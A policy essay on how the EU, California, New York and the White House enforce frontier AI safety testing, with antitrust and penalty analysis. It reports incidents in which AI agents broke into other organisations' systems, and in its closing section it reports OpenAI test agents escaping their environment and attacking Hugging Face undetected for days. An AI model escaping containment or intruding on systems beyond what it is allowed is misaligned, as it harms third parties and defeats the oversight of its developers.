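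Its actual steps have been milder. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those with the most capable models. The requests cover cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them from the point of view of a lawyer who represents developers.

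Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects a developer to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Office measures every developer against the code, including those that declined to sign it. Those developers could choose their own methods but would still have to address the subjects the code covers, which would give the code much more influence than its legal status suggests.

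The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Both companies have signed the code, so signing evidently doesn't stop the Office from questioning a developer.

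Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, so it is open to argument whether it covers a model that misbehaves during an internal test. Excluding such tests would leave a serious gap, because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened in testing.

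Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. This is another reason for a regulator to favour a code, because a small team can learn one document well and check many companies against it, whereas each company that declines the code gives the team a new method to study. But if too many large developers declined, the team might not have time to study their alternatives properly, and developers could then decline the code with little scrutiny.

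### How California and New York enforce a company's own rules

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its framework. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks.

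New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, works in much the same way. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026), by three staff members of the AI governance company Trustible, sets out its main duties. A developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and what thresholds it uses, and must update the framework every year. It must implement the framework as well as publish it, so ignoring the framework breaks the law. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions.

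Without a law like SB 53 or the RAISE Act, a developer that quietly dropped a published promise would risk little beyond embarrassment, unless a regulator could show that the promise had deceived customers. Careful developers would worry that a rival was ignoring its own framework to release a model sooner. These laws give each developer some assurance that its rivals will keep their public promises.

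Promises can also be easier to enforce than general duties. If a law requires "adequate" testing, a court has to decide how many hours experts should spend attacking the model, and the company will know more about this than the judge. If the company promised 300 hours and did 100, the court only has to compare the hours promised with the hours done. The company can't easily argue that the requirement was unreasonable, because it wrote it.

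In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give another reason to start with companies' own frameworks. They think policymakers face an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. Legislators who later want a stricter law can learn from several published frameworks and a record of incidents.

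A year after SB 53 passed, the report is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, so it is better evidence of what remains unsettled than of whether the law has made models safer. Singer and colleagues say that California still has to work out which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident information. They also want the state to get better at evaluating models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call the law "a critical first step". Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One author now works for Anthropic, another works for California's emergency services office, and a member of the report's advisory group works for OpenAI.

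It is also hard to tell which developers are covered. Both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Trustible's staff name OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as examples. CSIS concludes from public estimates of computing power that in practice the thresholds would cover only OpenAI and xAI. Developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to guess, and a developer may not know whether the law holds its rivals to their promises.

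These laws passed, which is a large advantage over the stricter bills in Congress. CSIS contrasts them with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would also have put duties on data centre operators and auditors and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. A weak law may do more good than a stricter bill that never passes, though it can also give legislators an excuse to stop there.

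### One common regime or several private ones

The EU's code comes closer than the state laws to making one testing regime stand out. It has one text, a public list of signatories, and a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where signatories try to apply the text in the same way. A developer that wants to do what its rivals are doing can see which rules they have signed up to.

The state laws specify only which subjects a framework must cover. In the two-firm example, if Firm 1 writes regime A into its framework and Firm 2 writes in regime B, both laws will punish either firm for skimping on the regime it chose, but neither law gives the firms a reason to choose the same one. It may even be slightly harder for them to adopt a shared regime later, because each has to rewrite and justify its framework before it can drop the old tests.

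| | EU code of practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules** | Independent experts, for every signatory | Each developer, for itself |
| **How a developer departs from them** | It shows the Commission another adequate method | It publishes a new framework and its reasons |
| **Who sets the pass mark** | Each developer, within a common process | Each developer |

The last row shows the limit of what the EU has achieved. Each signatory to the code still writes its own framework and decides how much risk is acceptable, so the code standardises the steps a developer takes more than the result it has to reach. A hospital comparing two signatories' models would know that both developers had assessed the same kinds of risk and, in most cases, let outsiders examine the model. It wouldn't know whether both models had met the same standard for acceptable risk. If the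 developers hadn't signed the code and were covered only by the state laws, the hospital would have to compare their frameworks line by line.

Company-written frameworks can still converge. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Oxford researchers that found that companies' published frameworks overlap a great deal with the safety measures in the code. The same few companies and many of the same experts helped draft the European and American rules. Developers that sell in both places also have good reason to write one framework for both. If they do, the code will largely determine its contents, and California and New York will punish them for breaking it. Trustible's staff expect more states to copy these laws, creating a de facto standard for developers.

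Convergence is easiest where rules differ only in strictness. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and somebody is injured as a result. California generally allows fifteen days to report such an incident and New York 72 hours, while the European code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours. But if one framework relies on attacks by experts and another on a safety case, a developer can't satisfy both by following the stricter one, because neither is a stricter version of the other.

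### Whether companies will write weak promises

The most serious objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that a company decides what it can later be punished for. Its lawyers will prefer a promise of "appropriate testing" to a promise of 300 hours of adversarial testing by experts, because the vaguer promise is harder to break and harder to prove broken.

The number of promises matters as well as their wording. Suppose one developer makes twenty precise promises and has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. If the slips are independent, it has a 33% chance of breaking at least one. A developer that makes only five such promises has about a 10% chance. The more careful company is therefore more likely to end up in court. Keeping the penalty small doesn't fully solve this problem, because the publicity may hurt the company more than the fine.

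Supporters of these laws can partly answer this objection. A framework has to cover the subjects listed in the statute, so a company can't leave out its thresholds. The company also has to publish the framework, so customers, journalists and its own staff can compare it with those of its rivals. The Oxford study suggests that companies did not all write as little as possible, at least while their promises were voluntary. It is less clear whether they will be as forthcoming now that a broken promise can bring a penalty.

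But a good framework on paper is not the same as good practice. CSIS also cites a tracker of how well companies kept the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, in which Anthropic got a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Legal enforcement should improve on that record, but only if someone outside the company can find out what it did. California's legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. A developer now only has to disclose whether it used one. (Illinois does require audits.)

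A company can also weaken a promise after making it. If a change to a model leads a developer to revise its framework, the RAISE Act gives the developer 30 days to publish and justify the new version. SB 53 has a similar rule for important revisions. A developer under pressure could lower its threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and give its reasons a month later. The public would eventually learn of the change, but by then people would already be using the model.

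European law has a better tool for a related problem. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office make commitments the company offers during an investigation binding. The Office must reject commitments that can't ensure effective compliance, and it must give its reasons. California could similarly let an official reject frameworks that are too vague to enforce. The official would need some idea of what counts as good enough, which brings back part of the difficulty of writing a government standard, but it is easier to recognise an empty promise than to design the best test.

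A lighter reform would combine the two approaches. The states could name the European code, or another public document, as the reference for every framework, and let developers depart from it if they publicly explain why. Stock exchanges have long used this "comply or explain" method for rules on how companies run their boards. It would give AI developers a common starting point while still letting them change their methods. The states could also require a developer to publish any weaker framework thirty days before releasing a model under it, so that outsiders had time to object.

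## The case for voluntary agreement, and the limits set by competition law

No federal statute requires American developers to let the government test their models before release, but five have agreed to do so. The White House favours voluntary agreement, and the case for it is good when so few companies are involved. Its main legal weakness is that rivals who try to hold one another to a promise may break competition (antitrust) law.

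### Why companies might agree without a statute

Companies can put a voluntary agreement into effect as soon as they sign it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took about a week, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and then sent round a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. By comparison, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law.

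The companies also know their own models best, and their staff can replace a test the same week they discover it no longer works.

Developers may even want to comply. In an assurance game, each party prefers to comply if and only if the others do. Suppose honest testing is worth 3 to a developer if its rival also tests honestly and 0 if the rival skimps, while skimping is worth 2 either way. The developer should test honestly if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will, so it needs evidence about its rival more than the threat of a fine.

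At least one developer, Anthropic, expects that it would slow or pause development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to a company essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). But a promise alone won't restrain a company that would rather skimp on testing even when it is sure that its rivals are honest.

A government invitation can help willing companies settle on one arrangement, much as McAdams thinks an unenforced law can. When a developer sees the White House ask for outside auditors and sees its rivals agree, it has reason to think outside auditors will become the norm.

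### The testing agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. They will share early versions of their models so that CAISI can assess the models' capabilities and security before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

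A developer that withdrew would not break any federal statute, and CAISI could not force it to hand over its next model. But it would lose the help of testers with classified knowledge, and its rivals might reconsider taking part. In the assurance example, a developer that was 80% confident in its rival would test honestly, but would stop doing so if news of a withdrawal cut its confidence to 60%.

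State law can make a voluntary agreement harder to leave. If a large developer promises in its published safety framework to undergo CAISI tests, California can penalise it for skipping one unless the developer has first revised the framework.

A separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models, also voluntary, followed an executive order of 2 June 2026. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a testing window of up to 30 days before release and a classified threshold. The timing resembles that of regime A, under which government staff run fixed tests. But the framework was still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Companies that have read a secret framework can coordinate on it, but a hospital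 can't tell which tests a model has passed, and a new developer can't prepare for them.

### What the White House accord requires

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for attempts to get into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

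The original text had no dates, but Stan reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It commits only to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

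These terms leave much of a testing regime undecided. They list the main dangers and call for an outside auditor, but each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own controls. The accord has no common pass mark and doesn't make release depend on the audit. A company could hire a lenient auditor to check weak controls and still keep every promise in the accord.

The accord creates no legal duty, and it can't bind companies that didn't sign. Microsoft and Amazon were represented at the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but neither signed. President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, which is plausible, since a signed promise is a clearer source of moral duty than most of those Finnis and Raz argued about.

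The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce the common test that is missing, but they also expose the companies to their greatest legal risk.

### How earlier promises fared

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more made the same promise that September. The companies did not commit to a particular test or pass mark, so a company could keep its promise with very little testing.

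The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for severe risk and not deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Developers' record of keeping these promises was mediocre, judging by the tracker that CSIS cites, but companies got used to publishing frameworks, which made it easier for California and New York to require them.

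Companies have been less willing to cooperate when asked to give up more. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. If so, developers needed a way to commit to each other that they would pause, and competition law restricts such commitments.

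### When an agreement between rivals is unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering the justification. A developer that loses such a case owes the victims three times their losses.

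A pact to delay AI models could count as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing not to sell something. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and consequences for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an unlawful agreement.

A good motive may not protect an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer could reply that an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic in such a case, but few company lawyers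 would want to rely on that argument.

Courts are more tolerant of technical standards, provided the process for setting them is fair. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association's electrical code, which many American states and cities adopted as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit for wiring and wanted the code to approve it. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel-conduit makers had followed the association's rules, but a jury still found that they had restrained trade.

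On appeal, Allied Tube relied on the principle that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court held that the principle did not protect the company, because the association was a private body whose members had an economic interest in the result. Developers would risk the same outcome if they filled a standards committee with their own staff and then approved a test that a start-up's model was bound to fail.

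### A lawful agreement to share test methods

Suppose three developers design a common test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They publish it, let anyone use it or propose changes, and leave each company to decide whether to run it and when to release its models.

This testing agreement doesn't limit what anyone can sell, so an American court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. The benefits are comparable results and less duplicated work. The main danger is that the test might favour the models of the companies that designed it, though open participation makes this less likely.

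Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, joint research ventures that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time owe only the victims' actual losses if they later lose an antitrust case, instead of three times those losses. If the sandbagging project qualified and caused $100 million of harm, the damages would fall from $300 million to $100 million. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to standards bodies that use open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in those bodies.

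The project would probably be lawful in Europe too. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, everyone can use the result on fair terms, and nobody has to comply with it. A standard that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful, but the companies must then examine its effects in detail.

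The last condition is awkward for a common testing regime, which is meant to bind every company. Competition authorities are most comfortable with standards that companies are free to ignore.

Even for shared tests, companies seem to have been more cautious than they needed to be. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already on the market. It also cites an argument that antitrust worries may discourage joint work on unreleased models. Companies could reduce the antitrust risk by sending unreleased models to a neutral tester that gave each company only its own results. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several ways to work together on safety.

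### A doubtful agreement to wait for one another

Suppose the three developers agree that none will release its next model until all three models have passed the shared safety tests. If the models pass on different days, the developers whose models pass earlier must delay release until the last one passes.

| | Day its model passes | Release day under the pact | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1** | 20 | 75 | 55 days |
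| **Developer 2** | 30 | 75 | 45 days |
| **Developer 3** | 75 | 75 | None |

The pact keeps two models off the market for a combined 100 days after they have passed the tests. It also means Developer 3 launches at the same time as Developer 1, instead of 55 days later. Developer 3 has little reason to hurry, because its failures delay its rivals too.

One argument for the pact is that a developer has less reason to rush its tests if it can't be overtaken. But a court might treat the pact as an unlawful limit on output without ever considering that argument. Even if it applied the rule of reason, the plaintiffs could point to a less restrictive alternative, in which each developer waits only for its own model to pass.

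That milder promise would be easier to defend because it delays only models that haven't passed, but it would still be an agreement between rivals to withhold products. A cautious lawyer would have each company make the promise to CAISI, or in its own safety framework, instead of to its competitors. The companies would also have to decide independently. In an assurance game, each company wants to promise only on condition that the others do, but a court might infer from such conditional promises that the companies had agreed with one another.

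Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that falls between these cases. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models, until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a great deal if the companies sign a formal agreement. The scheme is easier to defend if each company contracts separately with the same auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another's work.

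A boycott would be risky too. If the largest cloud companies agreed not to host any model that hadn't passed their test, they could shut a smaller developer out of the market. Some of them sell competing models, which would make their motives look worse. The European guidelines include a similar case as an example of an agreement whose purpose is to restrict competition. In that example, manufacturers set a standard and press others not to sell products that don't meet it.

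### Encouragement is not a legal defence

On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action in California accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

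The plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake. Their case may well fail, since executives who separately say they favour a slowdown have not necessarily agreed to one. But the lawsuit gives companies a reason to say less to each other, even about tests they could lawfully share.

The government's support for the accord would give companies only limited protection in such a case. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Consumers and state attorneys general could still sue over companies' efforts to meet the accord's deadlines. The FTC is unlikely to do so, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed those deadlines.

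Felstead observes that companies obeying a binding legal mandate are plainly not conspiring. If Congress required every developer to wait for its own model to pass safety testing before releasing it, the companies would not need an agreement with each other. An order from an official with statutory power to block a release would have much the same effect, but a request from that official would not.

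Developers that can't agree among themselves to test without legal risk may also lobby together for a law requiring them all to do so. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), even the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

### The proposed exemption

Some members of Congress would rather let the companies agree among themselves. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), proposed in July 2026, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information about serious AI risks, such as help with weapons, loss of human control and theft of models. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing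 the risk and the restriction.

The companies would not have to wait for an answer. But in court they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of their conduct that had another purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

The agreement to wait for all three models might qualify, but Developer 3 would have trouble proving that catching up with its rivals played no substantial part in its decision. The milder promise would be easier to justify. Either way, the department would have to keep the notice confidential, so customers might not know why a new model was late.

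Bob Latta, a Republican, had offered a similar text in the House a month earlier as an amendment to another bill (Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). His version would give companies less certainty because they would lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", whereas the Senate bill leaves the decision to a court.

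Supporters argue that the current uncertainty about antitrust law is dangerous. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published by Just Security, warns that American companies are not working together to stop foreign rivals from copying their models' abilities. But the Trump administration has been hostile to a broader exemption that AI companies sought for a coordinated slowdown, and called their request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that simultaneously ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

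Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many did want guidance from the agencies, perhaps through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their proposed plan. In February 2026, the department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged them to include a safe harbour for AI safety.

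Guidance is probably enough for shared tests, which are mostly lawful already. It would do less for an agreement to delay release, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop a consumer from suing. An exemption would solve that problem, but it would only permit developers to bind one another, not require them to. A developer that refused to join could release an untested model while the others waited, and might earn more because they were waiting.

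## What penalties must be to stop free-riding

A large enough penalty can stop a developer from releasing a poorly tested model while its rivals wait. The size needed depends on what the developer gains by skimping on testing, how likely it is to get caught, and what it expects its rivals to do.

### Two thresholds

Suppose two firms are subject to the same testing regime, and each decides whether to comply honestly or skimp. The table gives their payoffs before any penalty, with Firm 1's first.

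| | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm 1 skimps** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

With no penalty, each firm does better by skimping on testing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 2 instead of 0 if the other skimps. Both firms therefore skimp and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

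Now suppose a firm caught skimping must pay a fine. The expected penalty, *e*, is the chance of detection times the fine, so a 25% chance of a fine of 6 gives an *e* of 1.5. Skimping is now worth 4 − *e* against a rival that complies and 2 − *e* against one that skimps. Complying is still worth 3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Whatever its rival does, a firm still does better by skimping if *e* is below 1, and by complying if *e* is above 2. Between 1 and 2, each firm does better by making the same choice as its rival, so the dilemma has become an assurance game.

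In this middle range, a firm's choice depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to its rival complying. On average, complying is worth 3*q* and skimping is worth *q*(4 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)(2 − *e*), which simplifies to 2 + 2*q* − *e*. The firm should therefore comply when *q* exceeds 2 − *e*.

| Expected penalty | How confident a firm must be that its rival will comply |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No level of confidence is enough |
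| 1.25 | More than 75% |
| 1.5 | More than 50% |
| 1.75 | More than 25% |
| 2.5 | It complies whatever it expects |

A moderate fine takes away the extra profit a firm makes by skimping while its rival complies, which a visible rule can't do. When *e* is 0.5, a firm that is certain its rival will comply still gets 3.5 by skimping and only 3 by complying.

Once *e* is above 1, a firm's choice depends on whether it expects its rival to comply. At 1.5, a firm that is 40% confident its rival will comply skimps, and one that is 60% confident complies. A legislature could raise that confidence without raising the fine by naming one test, setting a firm starting date and publishing a list of the companies that have passed. Otherwise, both firms may skimp and pay the fine, leaving each with an expected payoff of only 0.5, compared with 2 if there were no law.

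With an expected penalty above 2, a firm no longer needs to trust its rival, though it still has to know which test will satisfy the inspector. But Crowe warns that heavy penalties can entrench a bad rule, which is a reason to keep penalties in the middle range while the standard is in doubt.

### What a developer gains by skimping

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is about $109 million a day, so a $1 million fine would equal about thirteen minutes of revenue.

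This comparison gives a sense of scale, but a fine should be based on the extra profit from releasing early, not on total revenue. A company that waits thirty days for a test keeps selling its existing models and loses only what the new one would have added. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%, and half of the increase would remain after paying for computing power. On revenue of $109 million a day, the extra profit is about $5.5 million a day, so releasing the model thirty days early is worth roughly $160 million. Total revenue over those thirty days would be about $3.3 billion, twenty times as much.

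The 10% and the half are invented figures. The real gain could be larger, because customers who switch during a month's lead may stay for years and the company can use the new model to build its successor sooner. It could be smaller if the new model is little better than what rivals already sell.

If regulators catch one skimping developer in four, the fine must exceed $640 million for the expected penalty to outweigh a gain of $160 million. This is the first threshold, which applies when the rival complies. In the game, a firm gains twice as much by skimping when its rival skimps too, so the second threshold is $1.28 billion. If regulators caught four in five, the thresholds would fall to $200 million and $400 million. Hiring more inspectors can therefore greatly reduce the fine needed.

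### The fines in current law

| Law | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | From 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | The same as New York's | From 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

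On these figures, the state fines are far too small to deter skimping. With a 25% chance of detection, a $1 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of $250,000, while the gain from skimping is $160 million. California would have to prove more than 640 violations to reach the first threshold, and New York more than 200. SB 53's penalty section, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), makes the fine depend on the violation's severity but doesn't explain how to count violations.

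Detection may also be less likely than one in four, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had already broken SB 53, which the company denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The watchdog couldn't sue OpenAI for the fine. New York's law also rules out private lawsuits over violations (New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026)), and so does Illinois's.

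Legislators had considered much larger fines, but even those would have been too low to stop free-riding. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the first version of New York's act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

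SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had a better formula. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that it capped the penalty at a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, with 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. The $300 million cap would be enough to pass the first threshold if regulators caught four in five developers that skimped on testing. Both caps would have risen as models became more expensive to train.

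Europe's maximum fine is much higher, at 3% of turnover. That is $1.2 billion for a company with turnover of $40 billion, which is OpenAI's third-quarter rate sustained for a year. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $300 million. This is between the two thresholds of $160 million and $320 million, so a developer should comply if it sees more than about a one-in-eight chance that its rival will. On these figures, only the EU's fines could turn the dilemma into an assurance game, and the public list of companies that signed the EU's code would then help assure developers that their rivals will comply.

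But this assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum. The European Commission's *Article 101* also bases the limit on turnover in the previous financial year, so a company that had tripled its revenue since then would risk only 1% of its current turnover.

The EU's rules also sensibly set the same maximum fine for every ground listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, including giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model. If the fine for obstruction were much smaller, a company that had tested badly could save money by hiding the evidence. The Commission can also order a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

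The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act depend less on fines, because keeping a model off the market takes away the gain from releasing it early.

### Penalties other than fines

A suspension is easier to set than a fine because the regulator can measure it in days, the same unit as the gain. If skimping lets a company release thirty days early, and regulators catch one skimper in four, a suspension of more than 120 days passes the first threshold. The regulator doesn't need to know how much a day on the market is worth to the company, provided that a day is worth about the same later as at launch.

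Suspending a model that is already on sale also hurts its customers. A hospital that had built its records system around the model would lose access to the model for four months through no fault of its own. Officials might hesitate to do that, and a developer that expected this would fear the penalty less. A check before release avoids the problem because nobody relies on the model yet.

Taking away a licence is harsher still, and works better against verifiers than against developers because a verifier's clients can go elsewhere. There are so few frontier developers that permanently closing one would do the public great harm, so the threat is hard to believe. Illinois has a rule that resembles a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure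 statement on file. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, plus any unpaid fees.

Governments can also refuse to buy from a company that skips its tests. They don't have to prove that anyone was harmed, and federal purchasing rules already let agencies exclude irresponsible contractors, usually for up to three years. The size of the penalty depends on how much the company sells to the government. If a company with revenue of $40 billion makes 5% of its sales to the government, a year's exclusion would put $2 billion in sales at risk. A company that sells only to consumers would lose no sales. The government also loses access to the excluded company's models, which may be the best available.

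Another weakness of fines is that shareholders pay them, while the executive who decided to skip the tests may already have collected a bonus for an early launch. Personal liability addresses this by penalising the executive directly. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The state wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct.

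A $5 million penalty would matter little to a large developer but a lot to most of its managers if they owed it personally. But companies can often insure or reimburse their executives, and managers who fear a lawsuit may stop putting their doubts in writing. A narrower, safer rule would require one executive to certify each test report and make that executive personally liable for any statement he or she knew to be false.

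People who have been harmed can claim damages without waiting for a regulator. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff sues OpenAI and Altman for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. He also alleges "negligent undertaking", which rests on the principle that anyone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it carefully. A published safety promise might therefore create a duty to the people it was meant to protect, even if no statute required the promise.

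The threat of damages works worst for the disasters that testing regimes are mainly meant to prevent. Suppose skimping on safety testing adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. A company worth $200 billion can't pay more than it has, so it expects to lose at most $20 million, and will skimp if it gains more than that by doing so.

### California's suit against OpenAI

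In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. According to the suit, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

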